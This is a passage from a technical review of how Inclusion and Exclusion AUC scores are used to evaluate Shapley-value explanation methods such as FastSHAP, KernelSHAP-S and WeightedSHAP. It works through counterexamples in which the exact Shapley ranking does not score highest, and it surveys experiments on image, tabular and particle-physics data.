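Jethani and colleagues repeated both tests with the average log-odds of the predicted class, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, in place of top-1 agreement. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99, so they keep rising after the class becomes the top prediction. KernelSHAP-S was again first on inclusion, with 6.80 on CIFAR-10 and 6.01 on Imagenette, against 5.36 and 5.40 for FastSHAP. On exclusion, Grad-CAM moved slightly ahead of FastSHAP on Imagenette (7.77 against 7.98). Jethani and colleagues fairly describe the order of the methods as roughly unchanged.

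In the log-odds results, every method has a higher Exclusion AUC than Inclusion AUC on both datasets, the reverse of the table above. This is odd because, if both log-odds curves used the same network and the same masks, it would mean that revealing the least important regions first works better than revealing the most important first for all eight methods. The paper does not explain this, so it seems safest to compare log-odds scores only within a column.

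After training, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, or about two and a half seconds. KernelSHAP took 1,089.5 minutes on Imagenette and 453.7 on CIFAR-10, and KernelSHAP-S took 586.1 and 460.1. Training FastSHAP took 146.5 minutes on Imagenette and 693.6 on CIFAR-10, so by these figures it saves time over KernelSHAP after about 135 Imagenette images or 1,530 CIFAR-10 images. The gradient methods need no training and took about a minute or less per 1,000 images.

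### The noisy maps that scored best

Jethani and colleagues looked at example maps before computing any scores. FastSHAP, and to some extent Grad-CAM, reliably highlighted the important objects. The KernelSHAP maps were noisy and did not pick out important regions. Yet KernelSHAP-S had the highest Inclusion AUC on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it led the next method by 0.07. Jethani and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "perhaps surprising given its high level of noise" and did not investigate it further.

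FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S estimate the same Shapley values, with a value function taken from a surrogate model. If both were exact, they would rank the superpixels in the same order and get the same scores. On CIFAR-10 their scores differ by 0.08 on inclusion and 0.12 on exclusion, so at least one of them must be far from the Shapley ranking. KernelSHAP-S does better on Inclusion AUC and FastSHAP on Exclusion AUC, and neither score is enough to tell which method is closer to the Shapley values.

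Noise should do less damage to inclusion scores than to exclusion scores, which explains part of the puzzle. Suppose an object covers 40 of the 196 superpixels and any 10 of them are enough to recognise it. A precise map reveals 10 of them in 10 steps. A noisy map that picks superpixels on the object only half the time needs 20 steps, a delay equal to 5% of the curve. Hiding the object means removing 31 of its 40 superpixels, which takes 31 steps with the precise map and 62 with the noisy one, a delay equal to 16% of the curve. The same reasoning may explain why the inclusion scores are so close together.

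This explains why a noisy map did fairly well, but not why it came first. Noise itself can't be the advantage, because the version of KernelSHAP with a starting image of zeros was also noisy and scored only 0.78 and 0.77. The surrogate model must have helped, perhaps because it and the evaluation model both learned from masked images. But FastSHAP also used the surrogate, so this doesn't explain why the noisy map scored higher than FastSHAP.

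The remaining difference between the two methods is how they reach their estimates. KernelSHAP-S runs the surrogate on many masked copies of the picture it is explaining, while FastSHAP predicts the values from patterns it learned on other pictures. KernelSHAP-S may therefore find small patches that trigger the class in that picture but that a smoother map would miss. Such patches would look like noise to a person but still affect the network's prediction. The 2021 experiment did not test this, and it is equally possible that the patches reflect quirks shared by the surrogate and the evaluation model.

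### Must a good explanation do well on both?

Jethani and colleagues responded to the anomaly by saying that an accurate explanation should perform well on both measures. FastSHAP does best by that standard, because KernelSHAP-S falls behind on exclusion and Grad-CAM on inclusion. FastSHAP also has the largest difference between the two scores. On CIFAR-10 the difference is 0.36 for FastSHAP, 0.32 for KernelSHAP-S and 0.24 for Grad-CAM, and on Imagenette the figures are 0.28, 0.21 and 0.22. Since a random ranking should have a difference of about zero, this comparison also provides some of the information that the missing random row would have given.

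Reporting both scores is better than reporting one. With inclusion alone, the 2021 table would have shown KernelSHAP-S as the best method by a clear margin, and readers would not have seen that removing FastSHAP's top regions hurt the evaluation model's performance much more.

The principle is too strong as a definition of accuracy, though. A counterexample is a picture of two dogs, each covering two regions, with a classifier that returns 1 if at least one whole dog is visible and 0 otherwise. All four regions affect the classifier in the same way, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. A ranking that starts with both halves of one dog has an Inclusion AUC of 0.625, since the score jumps to 1 at the second step. Its Exclusion AUC is also 0.625, because the other dog stays intact for the first two removals. A ranking that starts with half of each dog scores 0.375 on both. Every ranking is one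 of these two kinds, so doing well on one measure means doing badly on the other. Because the exact Shapley values are all tied, their scores depend on how the tie is broken.

Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy, though rarely in such a pure form. A low score on one of the two measures is therefore a reason to examine a map more closely, but it doesn't prove that the map's values are wrong. Because both measures depend only on the ranking, a map can score high on both and still have incorrect values.

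Later work has not always observed this limit. Napolitano and Cagliero (2024) present *BONES*, a software library for comparing neural estimators of Shapley values. They recommend using the two scores together and define the best explainer as the one with the highest Inclusion AUC and the lowest Exclusion AUC. They do not say what to do when no explainer has both. The library's image methods do not include KernelSHAP-S, so its users would not run into the conflict from 2021.

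In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025), Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues present ViaSHAP, a classifier that estimates a Shapley value for each feature and adds these up to form its prediction. On tabular data, they checked the estimates against converged KernelSHAP values. On CIFAR-10, they included and excluded the top-ranked features, as Jethani and colleagues had done, and concluded that ViaSHAP approximates Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP. The tabular comparison can support that kind of conclusion, but the image comparison can support only the weaker one that ViaSHAP's rankings better identify the regions its predictions depend on.

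### One name for several scores

The 2021 protocol is quite specific, but later papers soon used the name Inclusion AUC for other quantities. *OrdShap* (2025) is one of the few that distinguish them. It uses "insertion AUC" for the area under the model's output and "inclusion AUC" for the area under the agreement with the original prediction.

In the FastSHAP experiment, "AUC" refers to the area under a curve of top-1 agreement. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) instead attribute to Jethani and colleagues a score based on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They describe recomputing this area after adding each feature, plotting the results and taking the area under that plot. Their description may come from the abbreviation,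 since "AUC" on its own usually refers to the ROC curve in machine learning.

For their own experiments, Kwon and Zou replaced the score with the absolute difference between the prediction from the revealed features and the full prediction, summed over all steps. Lower is better. When no partial image scores higher than the full one, this measure orders rankings exactly as the average of the recorded class scores does. But if the full image has a probability of 0.6 and its top regions alone reach 0.9, the area under the probability curve goes up, while Kwon and Zou count the extra 0.3 as an error.

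*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) uses another version, in which the height of the curve is the average log-likelihood of the true label, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the evaluation model assigns to it. The scores are negative, and values closer to zero are better. This version measures how well the top regions predict the correct answer, so a map that faithfully explains a classifier's mistake lowers the score. The score also depends on whether the model's probabilities are realistic. One test in the paper used equal numbers of retinal photographs for five degrees of eye disease. Assigning each degree a probability of one fifth, whatever the photograph, would score −1.61, and five of the ten methods scored lower.

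KernelSHAP-S, which the 2023 paper calls SHAP-S, again beat FastSHAP on those retinal images (−1.62 against −1.85) and on hospital discharge notes (−0.614 against −0.627). FastSHAP was slightly ahead on heart recordings, but the intervals overlapped. All these maps explained the predicted class. The 2021 anomaly was therefore not limited to small pictures or to top-1 agreement. On CIFAR-10, a variant called SHAP-KL scored better than KernelSHAP-S (−1.008 against −1.461). SHAP-KL values a set of regions by how closely it reproduces the probabilities of all the classes.

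Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, got the opposite result. They compared their own trained explainer, SimSHAP, with FastSHAP and others on CIFAR-10. They say they follow the FastSHAP protocol, but their score is closer to the one from 2018. They plot the output for the target class, rescaled so that each insertion curve runs from 0 to 1, and they start insertion from a blurred image and end deletion at zeros. They also used a slightly finer grid, with 16 by 16 superpixels instead of 14 by 14, and a ResNet-18 classifier instead of a ResNet-50.

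| Method | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Deletion AUC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SimSHAP | 0.757 | −0.302 |
| FastSHAP | 0.748 | −0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | −0.075 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.542 | −0.305 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.430 | −0.443 |

Here FastSHAP is far ahead of KernelSHAP-S on insertion and behind it on deletion, the reverse of what Jethani and colleagues found on the same dataset. Too many things changed between the two experiments to attribute the reversal to any one of them. A reader who thought both experiments used the same measure would see FastSHAP's scores of 0.78 and 0.748 and assume that the results agreed.

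Deletion scores can be negative because the rescaling sets the score of the fully blacked-out picture to 0. A negative area means that many partly deleted pictures scored below the blacked-out one, so the remaining regions lowered the score for the class. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a reliable estimator should do well on both measures, and they recommend SimSHAP for that reason.

Napolitano and Cagliero define inclusion by the increase in the model's "prediction score" but describe the plotted curve as the predictor's accuracy, which leaves the measured quantity unclear. *ShapBPT* (2026) integrates the value function, so its score uses the same removal rule that defines the Shapley values. It also takes absolute values for two of the gradient methods because this improved their scores. The treatment of negative importance can therefore change the pixel ranking before the test begins.

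The three-region picture shows how much the choice of quantity matters. Suppose the class comes out on top whenever its probability is at least 0.5, and that it is also the true label. Three of the possible rankings then score as follows:

| Quantity | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.633 | 0.567 | 0.500 |
| Class probability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
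| Top-1 agreement | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| Log-odds | 0.732 | 0.450 | 0.000 |
| Log-likelihood | −0.667 | −0.838 | −0.863 |
| Summed prediction error (lower is better) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Five of the six quantities rank B, A, C above A, C, B. Top-1 agreement ranks them the other way, because A alone is enough to make the class win and revealing more regions cannot raise the score further. It also gives A, C, B the same score as the Shapley order A, B, C, even though C contributes nothing. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces the effect of such ties, but under the 2021 protocol the order of the regions revealed after the class has securely taken the lead still does not affect the score.

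## Small models in which the exact Shapley ranking does not win

The exact Shapley ranking does not always get the highest Inclusion AUC, although researchers who use the metric to judge estimates of Shapley values assume that it does. It scores highest in the three-region picture, but Hama and colleagues built another model with three features in which a different ranking scores higher. They also found a class of models in which the exact ranking always scores highest.

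### Additive models and increasing functions of them

A value function is additive if each feature $i$ adds a fixed amount $a_i$ to the output, whichever other features are visible. All of the feature's marginal contributions then equal $a_i$, so its Shapley value, which is their average, is also $a_i$.

Suppose that features $i$ and $j$ come one after the other in a ranking, just after the set $S$. Swapping them changes only one point on the curve, which is $v(S)+a_i$ if $i$ comes first and $v(S)+a_j$ if $j$ does. That point is higher when the feature with the larger amount comes first, so a swap improves any ranking that has a smaller amount directly ahead of a larger one. The best ranking therefore runs from the largest amount to the smallest, which is the Shapley order.

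Hama and colleagues prove the same for any strictly increasing function $h$ of an additive model:

$$v(S)=h\Bigl(c+\sum_{i\in S}a_i\Bigr).$$

Logistic regression has this form. The sum in brackets is the log-odds, and $h$ turns it into a probability. Suppose $c$ is −3 and the three amounts are 3, 2 and 1. Feature 1 alone raises the probability by 0.45 and feature 2 alone by 0.22, but together they raise it by 0.83, so their interaction is 0.16. The Shapley values of the probability are 0.51, 0.27 and 0.12, in the same order as the amounts.

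The Shapley values must be in the same order as the amounts $a_i$. If $a_i$ is larger than $a_j$, replacing $j$ with $i$ in any set raises the log-odds and therefore the probability. The difference between the two Shapley values is a weighted average of $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})$ over all sets $S$ that contain neither feature, so it is positive. For the same reason, the $k$ features with the largest amounts have the highest probability of any set of $k$ features. Adding features in Shapley order therefore gives the highest possible probability at every step of the inclusion curve, and removing them in that order gives the lowest possible probability at every step of the exclusion curve. Such models cannot produce the conflict between the two scores that arose in the picture of two dogs.

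The same class of functions appears in research on choosing training data. There the "features" are training examples, the value function is the accuracy of a model trained on a subset of them, and a common method keeps the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley values. Each point on an inclusion curve similarly keeps the $k$ highest-ranked features. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that selecting examples by Shapley value gives the best set when the value function is an increasing function of a sum. They also fitted functions of this form to real value functions and found that the closer the fit, the better Shapley selection worked.

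A neural network's last step turns scores into probabilities much as logistic regression does, but the scores need not be additive over the superpixels of a photograph. For example, a dog's second ear adds less to the score for "dog" once the first is visible.

A weaker condition, more plausible for images, is that replacing a background superpixel with one from the object never lowers the class score, whatever else is visible. Under this condition, the Shapley ranking puts the whole object ahead of the background, apart from ties. Wang and colleagues prove the equivalent result for clean and mislabelled training data. If the object covers 40 superpixels, the curve is as high as it can be at step 40. It may be lower than it could be before then, because the condition does not determine the best order within the object.

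### How an interaction enters the area

When features interact, the area depends on when each interaction appears. The interaction $\Delta_u$ of a set $u$ is the part of its joint effect that its smaller subsets do not explain. For a single feature it is the effect of that feature alone. For two features it is

$$\Delta_{\{1,2\}}=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing).$$

The value of any set is the sum of the interactions of all its subsets, with $v(\varnothing)$ as the term for the empty set.

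An interaction therefore counts only from the point where its last member appears. If the last member of $u$ is in position $\ell(u)$ of the ranking, $\Delta_u$ is part of the points from $\ell(u)$ to $d$, which makes $d-\ell(u)+1$ points. Adding up all the points of the curve gives the formula of Hama and colleagues:

$$\text{area}=\sum_{u}\bigl(d-\ell(u)+1\bigr)\,\Delta_u.$$

They sum the points instead of averaging trapezoids. For the empty set, $\ell(u)$ is 0.

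Shapley values use the same interactions in a different way. They split each one equally among its members:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{u\ni i}\frac{\Delta_u}{|u|}.$$

In the area, by contrast, the effect of a pair's interaction depends only on the position of whichever feature is added later. If the interaction is positive, completing the pair early increases the area. If it is negative, because the two features carry overlapping evidence, leaving one of them until late is better. Splitting the interaction equally changes both features' scores by the same amount, so it cannot by itself place one early and the other late.

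### Two regions with overlapping evidence

Hama and colleagues use this in their counterexample. Features 1, 2 and 3 have individual effects of 3, 2 and 1, and features 1 and 2 have an interaction $A$. If $A=-1.5$ and the starting value is 0, features 1 and 2 together give 3.5 instead of 5, features 1 and 3 give 4, features 2 and 3 give 3, and all three give 4.5. The interaction is split equally between features 1 and 2, so the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1.

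The Shapley order 1, 2, 3 has the points 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which add up to 11. The order 1, 3, 2 has the points 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which add up to 11.5. The formula gives the same totals, with 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 2 × 1.5 = 11 for the Shapley order and 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 − 1 × 1.5 = 11.5 for the other order.

If all the values in the example are divided by 5, they can be read as probabilities for a picture of a dog. The dog's face alone gives a probability of 0.6, its body 0.4 and its lead 0.2. Face and body show much the same evidence, so together they give only 0.7, while face and lead give 0.8. The whole picture gives 0.9. Once the face is visible, the lead adds 0.2 and the body only 0.1. The body still has the higher Shapley value, 0.25 against 0.20, because it comes before the face in half of all orders and adds more when it does. The usual Inclusion AUC is 0.583 for the Shapley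 order (face, body, lead) and 0.617 for the order face, lead, body.

The Shapley ranking fails only when the interaction $A$ is between −2 and −1. After feature 1, feature 2 adds $2+A$ and feature 3 adds 1, so feature 3 should come next if $A$ is below −1. But the Shapley value of feature 2 is $2+A/2$, which stays above 1 until $A$ reaches −2, so the ranking still puts feature 2 next. With only two features the ranking never fails, because the difference between their Shapley values is $v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})$.

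Random rankings average a total of 10 here, according to the formula given with the 2018 test. The Shapley order scores 1 point more than that and the best order 1.5 points more, so the Shapley order achieves two thirds of the possible gain over a random ranking.

### Inclusion and exclusion together

The exclusion scores of the same model tell a different story. The totals below are again sums of points:

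| Ranking | Inclusion (higher is better) | Exclusion (lower is better) | Inclusion minus exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (Shapley) | 11 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 9.5 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9.5 | 11.5 | −2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8.5 | 11 | −2.5 |

The Shapley order scores best on exclusion and has the largest difference between the two scores. The model stops detecting the dog only after both regions that show the same evidence are removed, and the Shapley order removes them one after the other.

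The result for the difference holds more widely. During exclusion, an interaction disappears as soon as the first member of its group does. Hama and colleagues combine the two areas and find that each interaction counts $d+1$ times, minus the positions of its first and last members. For a pair, the first and last members are the whole group, so the two positions count equally, just as the Shapley value splits the interaction equally. If no more than two features ever interact at once, the difference between the two areas is therefore

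$$\sum_i\bigl(d+1-2\,\text{pos}(i)\bigr)\,\phi_i,$$

where $\text{pos}(i)$ is the position of feature $i$. This sum is largest when the features are in Shapley order. For models of this kind, the advice of Jethani and colleagues to look at both scores has a firm basis, as long as both curves use the removal rule that defines the Shapley values.

The result does not hold for larger groups, because the positions of their middle members have no effect on the areas. Suppose a picture has five regions, four showing the same striped fur and one showing a tail. The first patch of fur added raises the probability by 0.6, further patches add nothing, and the tail adds 0.2. Each patch has a Shapley value of 0.15, so the tail ranks first. This order has an Inclusion AUC of 0.60 and an Exclusion AUC of 0.56. Starting with one patch of fur, then the tail, then the other patches gives 0.68 and 0.60. The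 second order therefore has the higher Inclusion AUC, and also the larger difference between Inclusion and Exclusion AUC, at 0.08 compared with 0.04.

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) reports an experiment that produced this effect with real data by adding three copies of the top-ranked feature and recomputing the ranking. The original feature lost first place to the one that had been third. Grids of superpixels have a similar problem, since a finer grid cuts one patch of fur into several that show nearly the same thing.

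### The same Shapley values with different best sets

One might hope to repair the ranking by using the Shapley values more cleverly. In general this is impossible, because the values do not contain the necessary information. Wang and colleagues give two value functions for three players:

| Visible | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
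| Second function | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three players have a Shapley value of 1/3 under both functions. Every pair is equally good under the first function, but under the second, players 1 and 2 duplicate each other, so 1 and 3 are a better pair than 1 and 2. Shapley values alone therefore cannot distinguish the two functions.

Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen for any two different sets and any list of Shapley values. Without assumptions about the value function, a test that compares two sets using only the Shapley values has no better worst-case guarantee than a coin toss. This is because a value function for 196 superpixels has about $10^{59}$ separate values, which the Shapley values condense into 196.

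The worst case is a poor guide to typical models. In practice, Shapley rankings fail because the top-ranked items can contribute much the same thing. According to *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on a varied test set has several parts, such as different classes, and each training example helps with some of them. Two examples can have the same Shapley value while helping with different parts, so picking the top values may select near-duplicates or examples from a single class. Tian and colleagues compute Shapley values for each part separately and give less credit for parts already covered. For an image, the equivalent would be to stop adding pixels of fur once enough are included.

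*MinShap* (2026) traces the problem to averaging over orders, using a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ directly influences the outcome. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add nothing. But $X_2$ adds something in every order where it comes before $X_3$, so its Shapley value is positive. When contributions are measured by explained variance, the Shapley values of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. An unrelated fourth variable that explained 1/2 would rank below $X_2$, although it would be the only one that adds anything after $X_3$.

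### WeightedSHAP and correlated features

Hama and colleagues' counterexample uses a model with an interaction. Kwon and Zou show in *WeightedSHAP* that the Shapley ranking can also fail for a linear model, which has no interactions, if the features are correlated. They use conditional averaging, under which knowing one feature changes the expected values of the others.

Their score is the summed prediction error from the previous section, which they call the area under the prediction recovery error curve (AUP):

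$$\text{AUP}=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\bigl|f(x)-v(S_k)\bigr|.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the full prediction. Kwon and Zou rank features by the absolute value of their importance, so a feature with a large negative importance comes before one with a small positive importance.

The first example used two linear models of two normally distributed features, with a correlation of either 0.2 or 0.6. In all four combinations of model and correlation, the Shapley ranking put the wrong feature first for a range of inputs. This range was larger at the higher correlation.

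For example, suppose the model returns $1.5x_1+x_2$, the correlation is 0.6, and the input is (−1, 2), so the prediction is 0.5. Someone who knows only that $x_1$ is −1 expects $x_2$ to be −0.6 and the prediction to be −2.1. Someone who knows only that $x_2$ is 2 expects $x_1$ to be 1.2 and the prediction to be 3.8. The Shapley values are −2.7 for $x_1$ and 3.2 for $x_2$, which puts $x_2$ first. But knowing only $x_1$ gives a smaller error than knowing only $x_2$, 2.6 compared with 3.3.

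Although the model is a plain sum, the correlation creates an interaction of −1.2 in the value function. The Shapley order still cannot lose on Inclusion AUC, because there are only two features. The area is larger with $x_2$ first because the point at 3.8 is higher than the one at −2.1. The failure here depends on counting an overshoot as an error and on ignoring the signs of the Shapley values. Without correlation, even the AUP has no such failures with two features.

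### A hundred features and thirteen weightings

Kwon and Zou then moved to 100 features, with the same correlation between every pair. Only the first 20 affected the outcome that the linear model learned to predict. Since 100 features have too many possible orders to check, they compared the Shapley ranking with two others. One ranked features by their effect when no others are known, and the other by their effect when all 99 others are known. Using exact values for all three, they found that ranking features by their effect when all others are known recovered the prediction fastest, and that its lead over the Shapley ranking was larger at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.2.

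In the linear model, a feature's last-place effect is its coefficient times the part of its value that the other features do not predict. Features the model does not use have coefficients near zero, so they come last when features are ranked by this effect. Their Shapley values can be much larger, because in most orders an unused feature appears before some of the used ones and helps to predict them. Conditional averaging gives unused features this credit by design, but it can push useful features down the Shapley ranking.

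In practice, the last-place effect is hard to estimate. WeightedSHAP therefore uses a compromise. It takes a feature's average marginal contribution to sets of each size and combines these averages with adjustable weights, where Shapley values give every size the same weight. At a correlation of 0.6, with all quantities estimated from samples, the results on 100 test inputs were as follows, with standard errors:

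| Ranking | AUP (lower is better) | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Last-place effect | 1.49 ± 0.06 | 9.23 ± 0.02 |
| Shapley values | 1.65 ± 0.08 | 6.16 ± 0.04 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 7.90 ± 0.11 |

The Shapley values were the easiest of the three to estimate and had the worst AUP. Each method's estimation error appears to be relative to its own exact values, so 7.90 does not measure how far WeightedSHAP is from the Shapley values. The gap between 1.49 and 1.65 is small compared with its uncertainty, though comparing the methods input by input might reduce that uncertainty.

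The figure of 0.77 should be read with more caution, because WeightedSHAP tries 13 sets of weights for each input and keeps the one with the lowest AUP on that input. The Shapley weights are among the 13, so WeightedSHAP can never do worse than the Shapley values by this measure. Keeping the best of 13 random rankings for each input would also beat a single random ranking. The result does prove that orders better than the Shapley order exist and are easy to find, but it is not evidence that the chosen weights describe the model better in any other respect.

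The tests on real data are more informative because they also measure how well the top features predict the true outcome, which WeightedSHAP does not use to choose its weights. Kwon and Zou trained gradient-boosted trees on four regression and four classification datasets. On the fraud data, the top 14 features from WeightedSHAP gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.995, and the Shapley ranking stayed below that for any number of features. On the airfoil data, ten features from WeightedSHAP gave a mean squared error of 0.53, and the Shapley ranking's error was always higher.

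The word "never" is surprising because all rankings end with the same full set of features. If the curves run to the end, the ten features must have predicted the outcome better than all the features together. A curve can also rise because a ranking leaves out features that make the model's predictions worse, which is different from ranking the important ones correctly.

The datasets also contained many correlated features, which could have hurt the Shapley ranking. Before training, Kwon and Zou tripled the number of features by adding artificial ones, each a mixture of the real features and noise. They report that the preprocessing did not affect the main result.

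The only image test in the WeightedSHAP paper uses examples from MNIST. On one picture of a 9, the top tenth of the WeightedSHAP map includes the final stroke, which distinguishes the digit from a 0, while the top tenth of the Shapley map does not. The examples were chosen for their large differences in AUP, so they don't show how often such differences occur.

### Exact Shapley values on trained models

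These constructed examples do not show how exact Shapley rankings perform on models trained for practical use. Hama and colleagues tested this on a neural network that predicts the combined mass of two electrons from 16 measurements made at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. Hama and colleagues measured how far the insertion curve rises above a straight line between its endpoints and averaged the result over 2,000 data points.

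The exact Shapley ranking came first of six methods, with an average score of 18.54. Integrated Gradients scored 18.29, LIME 17.32 and a random order −0.38. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, but the point-by-point difference between the top two methods averaged 0.246, with a standard error of only 0.025. The Shapley ranking also came first on deletion, and it stayed first on both measures when the researchers chose the reference points in two other ways. So the ranking can fail in the counterexample and still do very well on a real model. The researchers did not search for the best order, so the experiment does not show how much higher a score could have been.

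The record depends on using the same removal rule for the Shapley values and for the curve. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) returned to the CERN data with a different rule, cohort Shapley, which defines $v(S)$ as the average prediction over the data points that resemble the input on the features in $S$. Scored by that rule, the exact cohort Shapley values came first with 10.21, and a fast approximation to them had 9.73. They then scored both by the earlier rule, which replaces features with those of one reference point. The exact values fell to 5.81, slightly below the approximation's 6.08 and about a third of the 18.54 for Shapley values computed with the matching rule.

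Decision trees provide a harder test because their Shapley values can be computed exactly and quickly. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) used trees trained on nine datasets and explained 200 predictions for each dataset. They found that an established exact algorithm accumulates large rounding errors on deep trees, so they wrote a more stable one. They then compared a method that searches directly for a good ranking with nine weightings from the family that WeightedSHAP uses, including Shapley values.

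The method looks for a set of features that gives a high prediction when the rest are hidden and a low one when the set itself is hidden. It starts with every feature half included, repeatedly adjusts the degrees of inclusion to increase the difference between the two predictions, and ranks features by their average effect over these steps. On classification trees, it did clearly better than the other rankings on insertion and was competitive on deletion. This was a demanding comparison because Li and colleagues used the best of the nine weightings for each prediction. The best weighting on insertion was often not the best on deletion.

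Li and colleagues also explain what a Shapley ranking does optimise. They replace the value function with the sum of per-feature scores that fits it best, as KernelSHAP's regression does. The top $k$ features by Shapley value are the best $k$ for that sum, on the measure that compares a set with its complement. How good the ranking is for the model itself therefore depends on how closely the sum approximates the model.

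### One order against all orders

These failures all occur because an inclusion curve follows one order, so it uses only one marginal contribution per feature. In the order 1, 2, 3 of the counterexample, the curve counts the 0.5 that feature 2 adds after feature 1, but not the 2 that it adds on its own. The Shapley value of feature 2 is 1.25, the average of the two. On a grid of 196 superpixels, a curve uses 196 marginal contributions, while the Shapley values together use about $10^{61}$.

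Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this. The area and the Shapley value have different definitions, but Hama and colleagues think each can reasonably serve as a proxy for the other. On this reading, a ranking that beats the exact Shapley order shows that Inclusion AUC is an imperfect test of whether Shapley values have been estimated correctly, and it doesn't count against the values themselves.

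Kwon and Zou conclude instead that Shapley values are the wrong target for a ranking. They argue that a ranking does not need the efficiency property, which requires the values to add up to the full prediction and forces equal weights on sets of every size. Doubling all the values changes their sum but not their order. Someone who wants to show a user the ten most informative superpixels can therefore drop the property and choose weights that suit the task. Kwon and Zou concede that there is no agreed measure of a good explanation, and that the best weights for inclusion may differ from those for exclusion.

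Both conclusions are sound, but for different purposes. Someone who wants a small set of regions that reproduces the classifier's prediction should search for one, and has no particular reason to start from Shapley values. Dividing the credit for a prediction among all the regions requires the efficiency property, and an equal split between two overlapping regions is then sensible.

It is wrong to use the score for one purpose and report the result as the other. Suppose an estimator for the three-feature model returns 2.25, 1 and 1.25 instead of the exact 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Two of its three values are wrong, yet it scores 11.5, while the exact values score 11. Explainers trained to find the highest-scoring order would learn to make this mistake. The same effect may have contributed to KernelSHAP-S's lead on inclusion in the 2021 experiment. Its lead of 0.08 over FastSHAP on CIFAR-10 is no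 larger than the gap between the exact Shapley order and the best order in the picture of the striped fur.

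## Experiments in which reference Shapley values were available

The small models prove that the exact Shapley ranking can have a lower Inclusion AUC than another ranking, but they do not show how often a higher Inclusion AUC goes with more accurate Shapley values in practice. A direct test would compare several estimators on the same images and check whether those closer to reference Shapley values also have higher Inclusion AUC. Researchers have reference values for tabular data and, with considerable computation, for images divided into patches. But most have measured accuracy and Inclusion AUC on different data or for different methods.

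### Accuracy on tables, Inclusion AUC on images

Jethani and colleagues checked FastSHAP's accuracy on four tabular datasets: census records (12 features), a bank's marketing campaign (17), online news articles (60) and company bankruptcies (96). They ran KernelSHAP until it converged and measured how far each estimator's values were from the converged ones. To get as close as FastSHAP on the census, news and bankruptcy data, KernelSHAP had to run the model 1,200 to 2,000 times. Evaluating each subset together with its complement reduced this to 250 to 1,000 runs. The best alternative, which adds features in random orders and pairs those orders to cancel errors, needed 200 to 500.

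The comparison on the marketing data was repeated with three removal rules: the surrogate model, averaging over other data, and fixed replacement values. Under every rule, the other estimators needed at least 200 runs to match FastSHAP, so its accuracy did not depend on the surrogate.

These are good results, although the census data is an easy case. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, so exact values would have required only two to three times as much computation as the KernelSHAP estimates that matched FastSHAP.

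The accuracy test used only tabular data, and the Inclusion AUC test used only images. The tabular results don't show that FastSHAP's image maps are accurate, or that Inclusion AUC would detect inaccurate ones. Adding Inclusion AUC to the tabular test would have taken only 97 model runs to score a ranking of 96 features. Stopping KernelSHAP after different numbers of subsets would have provided a series of estimates with known errors to score.

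Zhang and colleagues later kept the same division in their tests of SimSHAP, as did Alkhatib and colleagues for ViaSHAP. Zhang and colleagues found that SimSHAP was about as accurate as FastSHAP on the census, news and bankruptcy data, then used insertion and deletion for CIFAR-10.

The BONES library of Napolitano and Cagliero offers two measures of distance from reference values. For tables only, it adds Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how many pairs of features two rankings put in the same order. For images only, it adds Inclusion and Exclusion AUC. Kendall's correlation would be the natural companion to Inclusion AUC, because both use the order of the values rather than their size.

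The two worked examples in the BONES paper follow this division. The tabular example compares each estimator with exact Shapley values on Monks, a dataset with six features. Napolitano and Cagliero report that neural estimators did consistently better than KernelSHAP and random sampling when distance from the exact values and computing time are considered together. However, six features have only 64 subsets, so an estimator is unnecessary. The image example uses Imagenette and plots inclusion and exclusion curves, but gives no distances from reference values. FastSHAP did well on exclusion.

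The CERN experiment by Hama and colleagues is closer to a direct test, since they had exact Shapley values and insertion scores for the same 16 features. Ranking the features by exact Shapley values gave the best score. But most of the alternatives were other kinds of explanation, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether the score can distinguish a good Shapley estimate from a slightly worse one.

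### Reference values for 196 patches

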